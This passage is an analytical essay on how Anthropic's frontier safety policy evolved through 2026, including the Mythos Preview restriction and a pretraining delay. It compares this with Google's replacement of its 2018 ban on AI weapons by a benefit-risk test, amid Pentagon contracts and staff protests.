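Delay also weakened the checks. The August report covered the company's models only up to 15 July, and METR published its review in November. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they made as much progress in those almost four months as they used to make in nearly eight. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews, but it didn't request one of the August report, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

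### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, citing a large increase in the model's ability to hack software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 required the restriction. They cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. A company that followed only its written thresholds could have released the model to everyone. Judgement has an advantage over rules in this respect, because rules cover only the dangers their writers thought important at the time.

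Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic's reason for the restriction. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. There is still a good case for the restriction, because attackers need to exploit known flaws and defenders need time to repair them.

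The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially, by advertising the model as exceptionally powerful and giving the company a reason to work closely with large organisations, but it delayed wider sales. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The two-month delay was a small part of Anthropic's seven-month lead, so the company gave up some revenue with little danger of a rival overtaking it in this area. The restraint was sensible, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

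### Six weeks, or two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He presented the delay as a way to hold the company to a higher standard, and no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

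Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use what researchers learn in the meantime. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than its current models do, getting it 42 days late would set research back by 42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days. The forecasters' model is more complicated. A delay by one company also doesn't slow the others.

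The six-week delay could be useful even though it has only a small effect on the date. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model much harder to steal, the benefit could last for years. The delay is therefore better judged by how much safer the model is in January, which the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone would expose it. The move of more than 100 staff also counts against the suspicion, because it is a sacrifice that an ordinary gap between training runs wouldn't require. An evaluator with the access METR had in the autumn could settle the matter by comparing the training schedule from before the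 decision with how Anthropic used its computers afterwards.

No published threshold required the delay. Anthropic had declared the AI research threshold met less than three weeks before, and the policy calls for stronger security, among other measures, once that threshold is met, so the delay was consistent with the declaration. But version 3.0 allows training to continue during the security work.

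### Did looser rules lead to better decisions?

The four questions from the opening chapter separate the steps that loosened the policy from those that restrained the company.

| Step | Did new evidence prompt it? | Tighter or looser? | Financial interest | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider footnote, May 2025 | None that Anthropic gave in its change note | Looser | Launch of Claude Opus 4 eight days later | No outsider |
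| Version 3.0, February 2026 | A forecast about rivals, not an event | Looser on pauses, tighter on reporting | A pause would have become very expensive | No outsider |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, a leap in hacking ability | Tighter | Lost sales, but also publicity | Nobody could have forced a wider release or kept the limits in place |
| Training delay, November 2026 | No incident, though the research threshold had just been met | Tighter | A later launch, with current models still on sale | Anthropic alone decides when it ends |

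The February rewrite is the most important and the hardest to judge. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue appears to have been growing about tenfold a year. That is 78% every three months, so a pause that interrupted this growth would have cost far more than in 2023. Anthropic had also just admitted that it could barely rule out having reached one of its thresholds. When a company removes a costly consequence that it is close to triggering, it looks as if it is drifting.

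There is also a reasonable case that the change was adaptation. With several comparable labs competing, a lone pause would have achieved less in 2026 than Anthropic might have hoped in 2023. The company explained the change publicly and offered Risk Reports in return, which METR could review. Without those reviews, outsiders wouldn't know about the 1.97 figure. I think Anthropic's reasoning was adaptation, but the effect was drift, because the company gave up the promise completely when it could have narrowed it.

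Anthropic's later restraint doesn't show that the looser rules were better. The earlier versions allowed it to be more careful than they required, so it could have restricted Mythos Preview and delayed training under the 2023 policy too. Anthropic wrote in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause, but it had always been free to do so. The change was that it could now continue without the safeguards it had once required. Showing that this led to better decisions would require a case where the old promise would have forced a harmful stop, and Anthropic said in February that there hadn't been one.

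The November delay may have come close to a pause under Anthropic's earlier policy. That policy would have required stronger safeguards before Anthropic could train the successors of a model that dramatically accelerated AI research, and any pause would have lasted until they were ready. Anthropic instead announced a delay measured in weeks and will decide for itself whether January is soon enough. If its security is good enough by then, both policies lead to the same result. If it isn't, the old policy would have kept training paused, while the new one lets Anthropic weigh the remaining risk against losing ground to OpenAI.

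The delay also weakens the argument that Anthropic could not make any unilateral promise and remain competitive. It stopped alone for at least six weeks, in the month its shares began trading, and still expected to keep up with its rivals. In February it could have kept a smaller version of its promise, such as pausing for up to two months whenever a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. That would have limited how far it could fall behind less careful rivals, and employees could have held the company to it when a pause was less convenient.

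## Google's list of forbidden AI uses, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google published a short list of AI uses it would not pursue. In February 2025 it dropped the list and kept a test of whether benefits outweigh risks. Anthropic made a similar change a year later, when it gave up its fixed limit on risk and began weighing risks against benefits. Google is a useful comparison because it is an ordinary corporation with no special legal duty to its AI lab's mission of benefiting humanity. Its list was a voluntary promise that management could change at any time.

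### A contract to analyse drone footage

The list came out of a staff protest. Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Dozens resigned (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles (Associated Press, *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2018).

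Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They began with seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and testing for safety. Google then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- Technology likely to cause overall harm. If there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
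- Weapons, and other technology whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help someone to injure them.
- Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The first item on the list was already a balancing test. The other three were prohibitions, though Google didn't define "principal purpose" or say whose norms counted as internationally accepted. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

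The list seems to have affected at least one large decision. Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, attributes this to the principles. But Google still took on military customers while the list was in force. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers under a contract called Project Nimbus. Google could argue that general cloud tools aren't weapons, whatever a customer does with them.

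### What replaced the list

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the revised principles on 4 February 2025. Google's *AI Principles* now call for developing and deploying AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". They include commitments to human oversight and testing but no list of forbidden uses. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the announcement didn't mention the deleted promises. The balancing test was still in the principles on 24 September 2026, according to Conduct Atlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks* (2026).

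Hassabis and Manyika gave three main reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had published common standards that companies could follow. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI, which they argued democracies should win, and they argued that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, told staff that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that Google taking part was good for society.

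The first reason is relevant to the old list, because a ban based on a product's main purpose works poorly when one model can write emails and select targets. But that is a reason to rewrite the ban to cover what customers do, and it doesn't explain why Google should be free to design a weapon. The third reason explains this better, since a company that wants to support national security will want fewer limits on military work.

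In the same announcement that loosened its restrictions on AI uses, Google published a new version of its safety framework, with recommendations for stronger security against model theft and a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities.

Human rights groups objected within days. In *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Amnesty International warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance and for software that speeds up decisions to kill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called what remained "an almost meaningless reference to human rights". In *Google Goes Mask Off*, a call to action for Google's workers, No Tech for Apartheid warned that they might have to build custom AI for armies.

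According to Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but workers could at least cite them when they objected to a project.

### One contract under both rules

Suppose the Pentagon asks Google to build a system that picks out possible targets in drone footage, and an officer approves each strike.

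The 2018 list bans the system if its main purpose is to help injure people. That is hard to deny, because the system exists to help choose whom to strike. A manager who wants the contract can't justify it by citing revenue, competition with China, or the lives that more accurate strikes might save. An engineer who objects can quote the ban on weapons, and a journalist who learns what the system does can tell that Google has broken its promise.

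Under the 2025 test, the manager can use all the arguments about benefits. Suppose the manager estimates that greater accuracy would save 100 civilians a year, while the system's errors would kill 40. The benefits are 2.5 times the harm, which the manager calls substantial. The engineer thinks easier targeting would lead to more strikes, and estimates 80 saved and 70 killed. Neither can prove the other wrong, and the principles don't specify what ratio is enough or whose lives count.

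| | Prohibition | Balancing test |
|---|---|---|
| What supporters of the project must show | Its main purpose isn't to injure people | Its benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks |
| What an employee can point to | A sentence that rules out the use | A different estimate |
| What an outsider can check | Whether the system does what Google ruled out | Very little, unless Google publishes its reasoning |

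The word "substantially" formally keeps the burden of proof on the people who want the contract. But they usually know the customer and the technical details, so an objector has to challenge their estimate with less information.

If the manager's figures are right, turning down the contract because of the prohibition leads to 60 more civilian deaths a year. The case for keeping the prohibition anyway is that the figures come from someone who wants to accept the contract. Turner argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

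The prohibition would be much harder to apply if the Pentagon asked only for general access to Google's model, for any lawful purpose, and built the targeting system itself. A general model's main purpose isn't to injure people, though an engineer could still argue that the Pentagon's use of it is an "implementation" that the list covered.

The balancing test gets harder too, because Google can't weigh uses it doesn't know about. Say the model's help with logistics and paperwork is worth 100 units of benefit, and using it for targeting would do 200 units of harm. If there is a 10% chance that the Pentagon uses it for targeting, the expected harm is 20 and the contract passes the test. If the chance is 60%, the expected harm is 120 and the contract fails. Without a right to learn how the Pentagon uses the model, Google can't find out which estimate was closer, so it can use the test to justify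 almost any answer.

### What Google accepted and what it declined

Five months after the revision, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage" and support military decisions, with applications ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The 2018 list would have allowed some of this work, such as logistics, but Google would have had to check each prototype against the list's ban on weapons.

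At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, said the "north star" for judging defence work was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Hassabis said at the same meeting that he was "very comfortable" with the approach, according to Claw Times, which relayed a report based on a recording.

The next month, on 11 February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It had advanced in the contest but pulled out after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). A company can therefore refuse a project under a balancing test, at least when the project is very close to a weapon. But Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.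 The ethics review became public only because Bloomberg saw records that mentioned it. Employees can hardly cite the withdrawal as a precedent if the company doesn't say ethics was the reason.

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Both sides reportedly agreed that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses the technology, according to a source quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Turner says that "should not" isn't binding and that OpenAI got stronger terms. The full contract is classified,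 so outsiders can't check these claims.

More than 560 Google employees published a letter of protest hours before news broke of the company's classified AI deal with the Pentagon (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). Google responded that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

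Google therefore refused to help build drone swarms but sold general access to a model that the Pentagon might use in other weapons. This fits the distinction in both versions of its policy between custom work for a customer and general-purpose tools. When Google sells general-purpose tools, it is less directly involved in any harm, but it also knows less about what the customer does.

Several employees left over the military work, including Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026. She had joined to work on electricity grids, and she wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would "have a net positive impact on society". She weighed benefits against harms, as Google's principles require, and reached the opposite conclusion from her managers. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) lists a "bruising internal fight over defense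 contracts", delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers among the reasons insiders wondered whether Google was losing its way in AI.

### Which came first, the wording or the decision

Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 before it published the list, so employees had no written ban to cite during the most successful protest in the company's history. But they gathered about seven times as many signatures as the letter of April 2026. Rivals were also less of a threat to Google then, and the government was not punishing companies that refused.

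Google changed the wording in 2025, before the contracts, but that doesn't show that the change led to them. Google may have dropped the list because it already wanted more military work, and its stated reasons suggest this. Project Nimbus also shows that the list had never fully prevented Google from working with armed forces.

The old wording would have made the classified agreement more awkward than any other contract. Google had promised not to deploy AI for weapons or abusive surveillance, but the agreement sold access for any lawful purpose and gave Google no veto, so it could not have been sure of keeping that promise. It would have had to negotiate stricter terms, argue that a general model isn't a weapon, or change the list in the middle of a public dispute. Google had deleted the promise by 2026, which probably didn't decide whether it signed but did make signing easier.

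Google's 2018 principles required a project's benefits to substantially exceed its foreseeable risks, and the project also had to avoid the three prohibitions. In 2025 Google dropped the prohibitions but kept the test of benefits against risks, so Hassabis's statement that "nothing's changed about our principles", made in an interview quoted by Transformer, is partly true.

The revision looks more like drift than adaptation. Google cited no incident or experiment showing that the weapons ban had done harm, the revision only removed limits, and nobody outside management could block it. The financial motive is less clear, since $200 million is little for a company of Google's size. Google's wider relationship with the government may have mattered more. Turner points to the company's many other federal contracts and the antitrust cases against it.

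The pressure became much stronger in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use". Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, so legal form alone doesn't explain the refusal.

Google's staff could still cite one fixed promise, a 2018 public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed it. Turner organised a petition in which about 250 employees asked Dean to oppose a deal with the Pentagon. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google made its own deal. Dean left in August, though Turner notes that no public information connects his departure to the agreement. The pledge was clear, but it had little effect when the people who had signed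 it couldn't or wouldn't stop the company.

Turner also proposed a 25-page plan to make the company's judgements easier to check. It combined fixed limits on certain uses with a seven-person review body, including two people from Google's cloud business. The reviewers would advise on contracts and could delay one by at most ten days. Pichai could still have approved the classified agreement against their advice, but all of Google's AI staff would have learned from a yearly report that he had overruled them. Hassabis referred the plan to senior policy staff, who by Turner's account never assessed it.
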